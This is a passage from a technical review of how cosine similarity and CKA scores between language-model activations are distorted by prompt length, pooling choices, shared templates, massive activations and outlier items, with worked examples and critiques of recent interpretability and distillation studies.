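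How far the argument applies to language models depends on where in the model one reads the activations. It applies cleanly to the final activations. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that any invertible change to them leaves the predictions unchanged, provided the output matrix changes to match. In *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, Nielsen and Grivas prove a related result about the output matrix's vectors for individual words: another model can assign the same probabilities for every input but have different cosines between these vectors.

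In the middle of a transformer, there is less freedom to rescale directions without changing the model's output. Normalization divides each activation by its length, and stretching some directions changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, which later weights cannot undo. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that for standard multi-head attention the freedom is limited to invertible changes inside individual heads and reordering the heads. So cosines between middle-layer activations are not arbitrary in the way that cosines in a recommender system can be. They still weight all coordinates equally, which the next layer's weights generally do not.

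The cosine between two activations u and v can depend on the coordinate system. A cosine of 0.95 could become 0.8 or 0.99 in a different but equivalent description of the same network. Equal activations stay equal in every coordinate system, and activations that differ only in length always have a cosine of 1. The cosine between Wu and Wv, the activations after multiplication by the weights that read them, also stays fixed, because the compensating change in W cancels the change in u and v.

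## How prompt length, averaging and shared tokens change cosine similarity

Two wordings of a question rarely have the same number of tokens. Before computing a cosine, a researcher has to average the activations across tokens, pick one token from each wording or match the tokens up. Each choice can raise or lower the score for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### Why averaging makes long prompts look alike

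Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the effect of length on mean pooling from a simple model. Each token's activation is a vector μ that all tokens share, plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of d coordinates. The noise adds σ²d to the expected squared length of one activation. Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged and divides the noise term by n:

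expected squared length of the average = ‖μ‖² + σ²d / n

In the dot product of two unrelated prompts the noise cancels on average, which leaves ‖μ‖². Dividing by both lengths, and writing r for σ²d / ‖μ‖², gives the expected cosine for prompts of m and n tokens:

cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + r/m)(1 + r/n))

The cosine similarity between two prompts' averaged activations rises whenever either prompt gets longer. Mitra and Kumar checked this on random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, each the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate. The ratio r of the noise's expected squared length to the shared vector's squared length is therefore about 41. With these values, the averages of two unrelated 100-token sequences have a cosine of about 0.71, and the averages of a 100-token and a 333-token sequence have a cosine of about 0.79.

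The shared vector in this simulation is much weaker than in most language models. For single tokens the formula reduces to 1/(1 + r), which is the usual measure of anisotropy. With r at 41 it is only 0.02, whereas the value of about 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers corresponds to an r of about 0.7. The derivation assumes a shared vector much longer than the noise, but the simulated noise has a length of 64 against 10 for the shared vector. The formula gives these values for other strengths:

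| r | Average cosine of single tokens | 100 and 100 tokens | 100 and 333 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| 41 | 0.02 | 0.709 | 0.795 |
| 150 | 0.007 | 0.400 | 0.525 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

Prompt length has almost no effect when the shared vector is very strong, because every cosine is near 1, or very weak, because every cosine is near 0. Short prompts are more sensitive. With r at 1, two unrelated prompts have a cosine of 0.91 at ten tokens each and 0.98 at forty.

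Suppose every token in a prompt also contains a component for the prompt's meaning, whose squared length is 5% of μ's. Paraphrases share this component, while unrelated prompts have components at right angles to each other. With r at 1, two ten-token paraphrases have a cosine similarity of 0.91, while two unrelated forty-token prompts have 0.93. Control pairs therefore need the same lengths as the paraphrase pairs. Centering brings the unrelated pairs to 0 at any length, but the paraphrases still rise from 0.33 at ten tokens to 0.67 at forty, because averaging over more tokens leaves less noise.

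Real tokens are not independent, so the token count overstates how much noise averaging removes. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models trained to turn a text into one vector. Repeating each sentence ten times moved the vectors of different texts slightly closer together. On a collection of scientific abstracts, joining each sentence to nine random ones moved them closer by about three times as much. Repeated sentences almost always kept their nearest neighbour, but sentences joined to a single random one kept theirs only about 70% of the time.

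Gao and colleagues also prove how far averaging moves a text's vector from the vectors of its sentences. If k sentence vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of c with one another, their mean has an average cosine of √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k) with them. For five sentences with c = 0.4, this is 0.72. A rewording that adds four sentences of background can therefore have a much lower cosine with the original question than a terse rewording does, even if the model captures the meaning of both equally well.

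### Python proximity and the CKA comparison

Mitra and Kumar tested whether length could explain reports that code models process other programming languages through Python. They ran solutions to 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, through four code models. They defined "Python proximity" as the cosine between a solution and its Python version, minus that solution's average cosine with the other versions. The length ratio, the shortest token count divided by the longest, explained 52% to 75% of the variance in Python proximity. Adding the depth of the programs' syntax trees and the fraction of shared tokens raised this by at most one percentage point. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations.

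They argue that Python programs look similar to the others because they have fewer tokens, but their formula gives shorter programs lower cosines. With r = 41, a 100-token Python program has a cosine of 0.77 with a 200-token Java program, while two 200-token programs have a cosine of 0.83. The cosine rises as the Python program's length approaches the Java program's, so the formula does predict the positive relation they found, with a standardized coefficient of 0.86 in CodeLlama-7B, but it can't explain why Python would look like a hub.

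The simulation doesn't resolve this, because its cosine falls as the length ratio rises, the reverse of the pattern in the programs. It falls because one sequence always has 100 tokens and the other gets shorter as the ratio rises. Solutions of similar length may also have more similar structure, and a regression on length cannot rule that out.

Replacing cosine with linear CKA changed the coefficient relating proximity to length ratio in CodeLlama-7B from +0.86 to −0.37 and reduced the explained variance from 72% to 13%. The items here are the tokens that occur in both texts of a pair, rather than questions. Python could be closer or farther than average with either sign of the coefficient, so the change in sign does not establish Mitra and Kumar's conclusion that Python is a hub under cosine and an outlier under CKA.

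Mitra and Kumar's explanation of why CKA avoids the length effect is also wrong. They write that CKA is invariant to invertible linear maps, and that a shift along the shared vector is such a map. But stretching some directions changes CKA, and a shift is not a linear map. CKA removes the shared vector by centering the activations. Kornblith and colleagues also note that linear CKA is equivalent to an older statistic, the RV coefficient, yet Mitra and Kumar report coefficients of −0.37 for CKA and +0.51 for RV on CodeLlama-7B. The two calculations must have differed somewhere, perhaps in centering or in the choice of tokens, and the change of sign is weak evidence until someone finds the difference.

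They take an average CKA of 0.9997 for both French and German in Mistral-7B as a sign of nearly complete convergence. Their method requires at least three shared tokens per pair, and they don't mention excluding the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in Mistral-7B at the first token, at punctuation and at some common function words. The tokens that an English sentence shares with its translation are likely to be punctuation, numbers and names, plus a start token if the tokenizer adds one. A single enormous activation in the same row of both tables can bring CKA close to 1. Recomputing the score without such tokens, and with sentences paired with the wrong translations, would show how much of the 0.9997 reflects meaning.

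Mitra and Kumar's explanation of their results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has a similar problem. Caption length explained less than 1% of the variance in cosine similarity with mean pooling, and 21% when they used only the end-of-text token. They attribute the first result to low anisotropy, which they say makes r small, but low anisotropy makes r large. The result may still fit the formula, because a very large r would also produce a small length effect, but confirming this would require measuring r in CLIP.

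The criticism also doesn't apply to *Do Llamas Work in English?*, by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, which they list among the studies that rely on mean-pooled cosine. That study follows the activation of the final prompt token from layer to layer, so averaging over different lengths can't have affected it.

### When the first token dominates the average

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) defend mean pooling in *LINGUAMAP*. They write that cosine similarity between the averaged activations "robustly captures" shared meaning even when two languages split a text into very different tokens. They argue that comparing individual tokens would add noise from mismatched tokenization. That is a reason to avoid token matching, but it doesn't show whether length affects the average. In Qwen-3-32B, they compared English exam questions with translations and found cosines near 0.99 for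 Spanish and French throughout layers 6 to 55. Arabic and Japanese scored 0.95 to 0.97, and Hindi scored just under 0.9. They interpret these layers as a shared space of meaning.

Massive activations at the first token, which smaller Qwen3 models have in most layers, could produce much the same pattern. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, Sun, Chen and colleagues report average values of 2,557 and −1,507 in the two massive coordinates, so the first token's activation has a length of about 3,000. The median coordinate magnitude of 0.2 suggests that an ordinary token's activation has a length of about 20. Even if ordinary tokens pointed in unrelated directions, the mean-pooled cosine of two unrelated prompts would be 0.9996 at 10 tokens each, 0.996 at 100 and 0.96 at 1,000.

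Here the cosine falls with length, whereas noise averaging makes it rise. Hindi often takes many more tokens than English, so a dominant first token would give it a lower score, but Hindi would also score lower if the model handled it less well. Pairing each English question with the translation of a different question would help separate these explanations. If those pairs also scored 0.99 in French, the high cosines would be weak evidence of shared meaning.

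In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well cosines agree with human similarity ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs. With Llama-2 7B, activations averaged over several layers gave a rank correlation of 0.12, while a weighted average of the final layer's token activations gave 0.58. The evidence is indirect, but massive activations may explain much of the gap, because they have largely disappeared by the final layer.

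The usual remedy is to leave the first token, and any other token with massive activations, out of the average. Removing the start token from the prompt is riskier. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models have massive activations only when the input includes the start token, but that all the Gemma models tested predict text worse without it. It is better to keep the token in the prompt and exclude its activations from the average. Researchers also need to treat both wordings the same way, since adding a start token to only one could change the cosine drastically.

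Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, increases the effect of outliers. In LLaMA2-7B, the value of about 2,557 would enter every prompt's vector. But max pooling also preserves signals present in only a few tokens, which averaging dilutes. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared max pooling, averaging and last-token reading for detecting environmental, social and governance topics in text. Last-token reading worked best for environmental topics, and max pooling worked best for social and governance topics.

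### What the average discards

Averaging can also give sentences with different meanings the same vector. "Did France invade Spain?" and "Did Spain invade France?" contain the same words. If they also split into the same tokens, the averages of their initial token vectors are identical in any model that adds position information only inside attention. Later layers can distinguish the two questions, but the average may still reflect the difference only weakly. Reversed pairs like this one make good controls because a paraphrase of a question should score higher than its reversed version.

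Hara, Kurita and colleagues study a more general version of this problem in *Why Mean Pooling Works*. Averaging token activations preserves their centre but not their spread, so two texts with quite different token activations can end up with similar vectors. The paper explains that models fine-tuned to produce text vectors can avoid this by keeping the token activations within each text close together. Mean pooling may therefore not work as well in an ordinary language model.

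### Shared templates and shared words

Prompts in an experiment often begin with the same instructions. In a causal model, two prompts with the same opening have identical activations for those tokens at every layer, because each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point. Suppose 80 opening tokens precede two unrelated ten-token questions, and all distinct activations are orthogonal and equal in length after centering. The mean-pooled cosine is then 80/90, or 0.89, while averaging only the question tokens gives 0. Subtracting the mean of all prompts' pooled vectors would also remove the shared opening if every prompt had the same length, but some of it remains when lengths vary.

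The activations of instructions that follow the question, by contrast, can reflect it, though how much varies. In the image generator Qwen-Image, *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) replaced each prompt's template activations with an average from 100 other prompts. Over 40 new prompts, the median similarity between the original and altered images was 0.99 and the mean was 0.93, so most images barely changed but a few changed considerably. This result doesn't apply to the last template token in a chat model, because the model uses that token's activation to predict the first word of its reply.

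Researchers can estimate a template's effect on similarity by using the same template for the controls. *Identity as Attractor* (2026), a small study, compared paraphrases of a document describing an AI agent's identity with descriptions of other agents. The paraphrases were closer to one another than to these controls. New controls with the same headings and command vocabulary, and nearly the same length, were closer to the paraphrases than the original controls were at every layer tested in a Llama model. The shared structure accounted for about 15% of the original effect.

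Prompts can share many words even without a common template, so word overlap needs a separate check. One simple measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. "What is the highest mountain in France?" and "In France, which mountain is the highest?" share six of eight words, so they score 0.75. But "What is the highest mountain in Japan?" also scores 0.75 against the first question. If the paraphrase has a higher cosine with the first question than the Japan question does, word overlap alone can't be the reason. "Name the tallest French peak" is a harder test because it shares only the word "the" with the original.

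*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports activation cosines alongside several measures of text similarity, including Jaccard similarity, string matching and a score that gives rare words more weight. It also compares two instructions on the same set of questions. This removes differences between questions, but the shared question text can raise the cosine between any two instructions, so the comparison needs unrelated instructions as a baseline.

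### Reading only the last token

Using only the last token's activation avoids averaging, but that activation depends strongly on what is likely to come next. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a merger that ends with "the CEO said the deal was" and one about surgery that ends with "the surgeon said the procedure was". Both are likely to continue with "done", so their last-token activations may be close even though the sentences have little else in common.

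Many benchmark prompts end in "Answer:", so their last token is always a colon, and the cosine between any two prompts' last-token activations may be high in early layers. In late layers, the activation increasingly reflects the predicted answer, so two unrelated multiple-choice questions may have a high cosine because both answers are letters. "What is the capital of France?" and "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" differ in meaning but share the answer "Paris", so a high cosine between them would show that the score depends on the answer.

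A common ending is still useful because it removes differences in punctuation, and the right ending can make the last token much more informative. In Zhang and colleagues' test, wrapping each sentence in a prompt that asked for its meaning in one word raised the agreement between last-token cosines and human ratings from 0.46 to 0.75 for Llama-2 7B and from 0.29 to 0.68 for Qwen-3 8B. A low last-token cosine may therefore mean only that the prompt didn't cause the model to encode the sentence's meaning at that position. *Identity as Attractor* found a paraphrase effect in its long documents with mean pooling but not at the last token.

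### Matching tokens by position

Another approach is to compare each token in one prompt with the token at the same position in the other. For the mountain questions, this would pair "What" with "In" and "is" with "France". If one prompt is longer, its remaining tokens have no counterpart, and dropping them can remove the words that distinguish the two meanings.

Activations at the earliest positions also tend to be similar whatever the text. *APE* (2025) compared keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a token receives, across unrelated samples. At the initial positions, the cosine similarity between keys was close to 1 after the first layer in two Llama 3 models, and between 0.8 and 0.9 in a Mistral and a Gemma model. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's activation can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens, so it can dominate a comparison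 that joins all positions into one long vector.

Counting tokens from the end avoids the first token except in very short prompts, but it still gives higher scores to prompts with similar word order. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) tested this in DeepSeek-V3 with a nearest-neighbour score that is 0 for randomly paired sentences and 1 when the nearest neighbours match. The test used about 2,000 sentence pairs with the same grammatical pattern and unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Concatenating the last six activations gave scores above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging them instead lowered the scores, though they stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, averaging the last three activations gave higher scores than concatenating them, probably because paraphrases put the same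 content in different places. In an informal check, the last token alone gave similar patterns but a weaker signal.

When a rewording changes only part of a prompt, researchers can match the changed part in one version with its counterpart in the other. *TokDrift* (2025) does this for code. It changes names or spacing without changing what the program does, then compares activations at the last token of each changed part. Most paraphrases of ordinary questions have no parts that match up this way. Even when parts do match, a difference between their activations may disappear later in the prompt, or a small difference may grow.

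Activations from the model's reply don't require matching prompt tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* leaves out the prompt tokens by default, and for reasoning tasks it prompts the model to solve the problem so that the activations reflect the solution as well as the wording of the question. But if two replies both say "Mont Blanc", the shared tokens raise their cosine similarity, just as shared words in the prompts do. To separate this effect from convergence before the answer, a researcher can compare the paraphrases with different questions that produce the same reply.

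## How a few extreme tokens or channels decide a CKA score

Linear CKA centers the activations, so a coordinate (often called a "channel" or "dimension") that is always 200 doesn't affect the score, even though it inflates cosine similarity. But centering doesn't remove large differences between items. A single token or prompt whose centered activation is many times longer than the others can push the score close to 0 or 1. A coordinate that varies far more than the rest can have the same effect.

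### Why large directions count for so much

Any set of activations has principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write linear CKA in terms of these directions:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · wⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

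Here λᵢ is the variance of X along its i-th direction, and uᵢ is a unit vector listing the positions of all the items along that direction. For Y, μⱼ and wⱼ are defined the same way. The term (uᵢ · wⱼ)² is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions, and it is weighted by λᵢμⱼ, so when X and Y are similar, each direction counts in proportion to its variance squared. If one direction holds nearly all the variance in each set, the score is approximately (u₁ · w₁)² and the other directions hardly affect it.

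Procrustes analysis makes a useful comparison. It rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the angle that remains. The cosine of that angle is the normalized Bures similarity (NBS). Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens to both scores when random noise of equal variance replaces one principal component, number k:

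CKA ≈ Σ λᵢ² (without k) / Σ λᵢ² (all)

NBS ≈ Σ λᵢ (without k) / Σ λᵢ (all)

Suppose the activations vary in only two directions, one with 90% of the variance and one with 10%. If noise replaces the smaller direction, NBS falls to 0.90, but CKA is still 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. CKA would fall this little even if the lost direction encoded whether a question asks for the highest or the lowest mountain. Researchers often report the Procrustes angle, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match. That score falls to 0.71 because the arccosine is steep near 1.

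Cloos and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots. CKA came close to its maximum of 1, yet a decoder was less accurate at identifying the monkey's task from the synthetic data than from the recordings. On the same recordings, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

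### Lowering the score by moving one item

The theorem by Davari and colleagues describes how far CKA can fall when some of the items move. Take a centered set of activations X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a subset S where it is and move every other item a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

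- ρ is the fraction of items that stay in place.
- ‖mean of S‖² is the squared length of the average activation in S.
- The mean of ‖x‖² is the average squared length over all items.
- PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions carry the variance. It is 1 when one direction carries all of it, and equals the number of coordinates when all directions carry the same amount.

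The formula doesn't include the direction of the move. Once c is large, the only thing that distinguishes items in the copy is whether they moved, so the score measures how much of the original geometry this distinction explains.

If S contains a single item, moving all the others is equivalent to moving that item the opposite way, because CKA ignores a shift common to all items. With 10,000 items, a participation ratio of 100 and an item of typical length, the limit is 1/9,999 × 1 × √100, or about 0.001. The score is therefore close to 0, its minimum, even though the other 9,999 items have the same activations relative to one another in both sets.

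This happens only if the item moves a long way. The table gives approximate scores for this example, with distances in multiples of the typical length of a centered activation.

| Distance moved | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

CKA falls steeply when the extreme item is around √(n/√PR) typical lengths out, where n is the number of items and PR is the participation ratio. Here that is about 32 typical lengths. At that distance, the item's dot product with itself is as large as the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the original similarity table. In a smaller set, a less extreme item can lower CKA as much. With 500 items and a participation ratio of 50, the steep fall comes at about 8 typical lengths.

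Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data and on image classifiers. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. The arrangement of points within each cube didn't change, and the cubes stayed separate, but CKA soon fell below 0.2, toward the theorem's limit of about 0.11. In a network trained to classify small photographs, they moved the activations of one class without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still label both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image among thousands also lowered CKA sharply, but only over much larger distances.

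Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. A version trained to make all layers look alike reached 85.5%, and one trained to make them all look different reached 85.4%. Two other versions, trained so that the table of layer-by-layer scores formed a picture of a Christmas tree or a sword, reached 85.5% and 85.7%. In the version whose layers all looked alike, part of a single class had moved far away from everything else in the last hidden layer, although the training objective did not specify that outliers should be used.

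These networks show only what is possible, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter such transformations. Language models are not trained to manipulate the CKA between two wordings, so the practical question is whether extreme items arise in ordinary models.

### Raising the score with one shared item

An extreme item that appears in both sets raises CKA instead. For example, two unrelated sets of 5,000 random activations with 1,000 coordinates each have a CKA of about 0.17 rather than 0, because a limited sample produces some accidental agreement. Lengthening the activation of the same item in both sets raises CKA above this value.

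| Length of the shared item, relative to a typical item | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.79 |

One item in 5,000 raises the score from 0.17 to 0.97 when its activations are 32 times the typical length, even though the other 4,999 items have unrelated activations in the two sets. The long activations can point in different directions in the two sets, because CKA compares only which items stand out. The item accounts for only about a sixth of the total variance, so a researcher who checked the variance might not notice a problem. But CKA depends on the sum of squared variances, and the item accounts for about 96% of that.

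Nguyen and colleagues found both effects in image classifiers. In very deep or wide networks, long runs of consecutive layers had high CKA with one another but low CKA with the same layers in a network that differed only in its random starting weights. In each network, a small group of images had positions along the first principal component orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images shared a simple feature, such as a blue background in one network and a white background in another.

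This explains both findings. The same images stood out in every layer of the block within one network, which raised the scores there, but different images stood out in different networks, which lowered the scores between them. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the largest positions, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one network, removing 1% was enough. They also trained networks with a penalty for any layer whose first component held more than 20% of the variance. This eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy, so the networks didn't need the dominant direction to classify well. The high scores did reflect how the networks treated background colour, but they gave little information about the other 90% of the images.

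### Outliers in language models

In language models, massive activations have the same effect as the blue backgrounds. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies massive activations at the start-of-text token as the main reason why activations in the middle layers collapse into a few dominant directions. Li and Subramani found that one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in middle layers with very large activations, such as those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Llama-3-8B needed hundreds of components at every depth. A CKA score for a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B may depend on one or two directions, so comparing it with a score for a model like Llama-3-8B can be misleading.

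The effect depends on what the items are. Suppose a researcher writes 100 prompts in two wordings each, pairs the tokens across wordings, and computes CKA over 2,000 token pairs, including each prompt's first token. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the first token's activation is about 150 times as long as an ordinary one. If it also points in nearly the same direction in every prompt, as Shi and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, the 100 first tokens form a tight cluster far from the other tokens in both wordings. CKA would then be above 0.99 even if the researcher paired every prompt with an unrelated one.

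If each item is instead the last token of a prompt, the data doesn't include the first token, but in LLaMA2-7B a massive activation at a final full stop can have the same effect. If 499 of 500 questions end in a question mark in both wordings and the remaining one ends in a full stop in both, CKA should be close to 1 whatever the other activations are. If that question ends in a full stop in only one wording, CKA should be below 0.05. If many of the prompts end in full stops, the score mostly measures how well the punctuation of the two wordings matches.

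Mitra and Kumar computed CKA over matched tokens of the same programs in different languages and obtained 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B but 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B. They interpreted these scores as genuine convergence. A gap this wide between two sizes of the same model is a good reason to check for shared outliers before interpreting either score.

A comparison between two models seems to show the opposite effect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base on pairs of related or synonymous concepts. CKA was only 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models, but 0.81 to 0.82 for copies with random weights. A score based on nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with the trained models higher at 0.18 to 0.30 and the random ones at 0.05 to 0.06. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes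 the reversal to a few dimensions with very large values in the trained models. This could explain the low trained score, since an item that stands out in Qwen2 need not stand out in FLAN-T5. The high score for the random models is probably due to the sample of only 24 concept pairs, since small samples raise CKA.

### A student, its teacher and a CKA of 0.99

*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how outliers, similarity scores and behaviour relate in language models. It concerns distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The main student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the main teacher Qwen3-4B. Before distillation, middle layers of the two models had a CKA of 0.99, but the student scored 24.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the teacher scored 82.9%.

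The high score also did not show which layers corresponded. Yang and colleagues computed CKA between every student layer and every teacher layer, using the same sampled token positions from 200 texts. Across the middle layers of both models, CKA averaged 0.98 and varied little between layer pairs. When they matched each student layer to the teacher layer with the highest CKA, the first 15 student layers all matched teacher layer 6.

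Other measurements suggest that the two models carry out their computations at different depths. Yang and colleagues used a tool that translates each layer's activation into a predicted next token. For "3\*2+2=", the student's layers showed the intermediate result 6 and then the answer 8, while the teacher's showed nothing readable until the answer appeared in the last two layers. But the teacher had worked out intermediate results much earlier. On a separate set of sums, a linear classifier could read the partial sum from the teacher's ninth layer with 94% accuracy.

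A few channels produced most of the apparent similarity. In each model, Yang and colleagues identified the 1% of channels with the largest average magnitude (20 of 2,048 in the student and 25 of 2,560 in the teacher). The largest had 47 times the magnitude of the median channel in the student and 57 times in the teacher. Because the models have different widths, they computed the cosine after projecting the student's activations into the teacher's space with a fixed linear map. At the first training step, this cosine was 0.88 with all channels and 0.29 without the top 1%. When they masked these channels in the CKA comparison, the best-matching layers moved closer to equal relative depth, and the CKA between the two last layers was only 0.38.

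Yang and colleagues then tested training that raises the similarity directly. They used an existing method, OPRD-Bridge, in which the student writes its own solutions and training pulls its activations at every layer towards the teacher's at the same relative depth. The student's score rose from 25.4% to 46.2% in ten steps. It then fell to 11.3% by step 62, while the projected cosine rose from 0.97 to 0.98. In an extended run, the score stayed between 9% and 11% from step 70 to step 150. A run with an 8-billion-parameter teacher showed the same pattern.

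The collapsed student still wrote like its teacher. About two thirds of its solutions ended in a boxed wrong answer. When asked for the greatest common divisor of 128 and 144, it set out Euclid's algorithm correctly, then divided 128 by 16 and got 1 with no remainder.

A high CKA can also reflect a real correspondence between layers, and aligning activations can help. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and a common lineage. CKA between layers at the same depth was 0.983, compared with 0.684 for the 1.7B and 4B models, and the table of scores had a clear diagonal instead of a uniform block. Training on activations alone then raised the student from 83.7% to 87.2%. A score of about 0.98 appeared both where layers corresponded and where they apparently did not, so the contrast between matched and mismatched layers was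 more informative than the level of the score.

### What the masked training run implies

Masking the largest channels out of the training objective made the collapse worse. The final score was 5.6% with the mask and 11.3% without it, which suggests that those channels had not misled the training. Yang and colleagues also tried the mask in methods that combine activation matching with ordinary distillation, which teaches the student to predict the teacher's next tokens.

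| Training method | Final score | With the largest channels masked |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at all layers, throughout | 11.3% | 5.6% |
| The same, plus next-token training | 55.6% | 45.3% |
| Activations at the last layer, throughout, plus next-token training | 54.8% | 42.0% |
| LastOPD: last layer only, fading out over ten steps as next-token training fades in | 59.7% | 59.4% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so LastOPD's drop of 0.4 points (before rounding) means little, but the drops of 10 and 13 points are probably real.

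One explanation is that the largest channels carry something the student needs, which would fit the experiments in which setting massive activations to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B. Another is that masking made the objective more demanding. With all channels included, the student starts at a cosine of 0.88 and training has little to correct. With the largest ones masked, it starts at 0.29, so the same objective pushes the remaining channels much harder towards teacher states that may not suit the student. A related test without masking supports this explanation. When Yang and colleagues made the activation term 1,000 times stronger in the method that keeps it on at the last layer, the final score fell from 54.8% to 33.9%. Both explanations could be true, and the published runs don't distinguish between them.

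Masking channels can fail in a training objective and still work in a measurement, because removing them from saved activations leaves the model unchanged. Masking the measurement does expose the inflation, but the masked score still doesn't track behaviour. At the end of training, the masked CKA between the last layers of student and teacher was 0.570 for ordinary distillation and 0.546 for LastOPD, although the LastOPD student scored 5.6 points higher on MATH-500. For paraphrases, masking can show that a few channels produced a high score, but not that the model uses the remaining channels in the same way for both wordings. It also hides any difference in the masked channels, which may affect the answer.

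### Remedies

The most direct check, which requires no theory about where the outliers come from, is to compute CKA with and without the most extreme items. After centering, a researcher can rank the items by the squared length of their activations, remove the top 1% and then the top 10% from both sets, center again and recompute the score. The ranking should include items that are extreme in only one set, because those items lower CKA. In the invented examples, removing the single extreme item brings the score back from 0.001 to 1 in one case and from 0.97 to 0.17 in the other. If the score changes a lot, both values are worth reporting, because the extreme items may show something real, as the blue backgrounds did.

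Dropping the first token is even easier, and token-level comparisons should do it by default, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Cárdenas Piepereit's reversed CKA scores come from data that already excluded the first token, and dropping it doesn't affect comparisons of last tokens.

Masking channels requires a rule for choosing them. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare GPT-2's activations for original and altered texts, including versions with some words replaced by synonyms. They first removed the five channels that varied most in the original text. Yang and colleagues chose channels by average magnitude instead. Variance is the better criterion for CKA, because centering the activations removes a channel that is large but constant. Measuring variance in both sets of activations is safer, since a channel may vary widely in only one.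 The number of channels to remove is still arbitrary, so researchers should report the score for several choices.

Masking doesn't fix poorly paired items either. Chan and colleagues cut both texts to 128 tokens and paired the tokens by position. They note that their CKA scores for synonyms partly reflect tokens that no longer line up.

A nonlinear kernel limits how much any one item can affect the score. The usual choice is the Gaussian or RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. A lone outlier has a similarity of about 0 to everything else, so it can't dominate the table, however far away it is. Large groups can still distort the score. In the experiment with two cubes, CKA with an RBF kernel also fell below 0.2 when σ was the median distance between points. It stayed stable when σ was a fifth of the median, but a kernel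 that narrow captures only very close neighbours, and Davari and colleagues found that it gave less informative results. As σ grows, RBF scores approach those of linear CKA, so an RBF score is hard to interpret unless σ is reported with it.

*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) proposes a variant of CKA that considers only each item's nearest neighbours. It gives each neighbour a similarity based on its distance and scales these values so that every item has the same total, which means an outlier has no more influence than any other item. The score stayed high as two clusters moved apart. In an image classifier, the blocks of similar layers faded, and disappeared in the later layers.

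This variant's advantage for language models is doubtful. Islam and colleagues also ran a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy and output between models. Their variant ranked best for image models, but ordinary CKA with an RBF kernel clearly ranked best for the two language models, BERT and ALBERT. Both are older models that process text in both directions, so the result may not hold for current causal models. For now, a neighbour-based score is more useful alongside linear CKA than in place of it, because when the two disagree, as with Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, researchers know to look for outliers.

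## How small samples, wide models and searching over layers raise the scores

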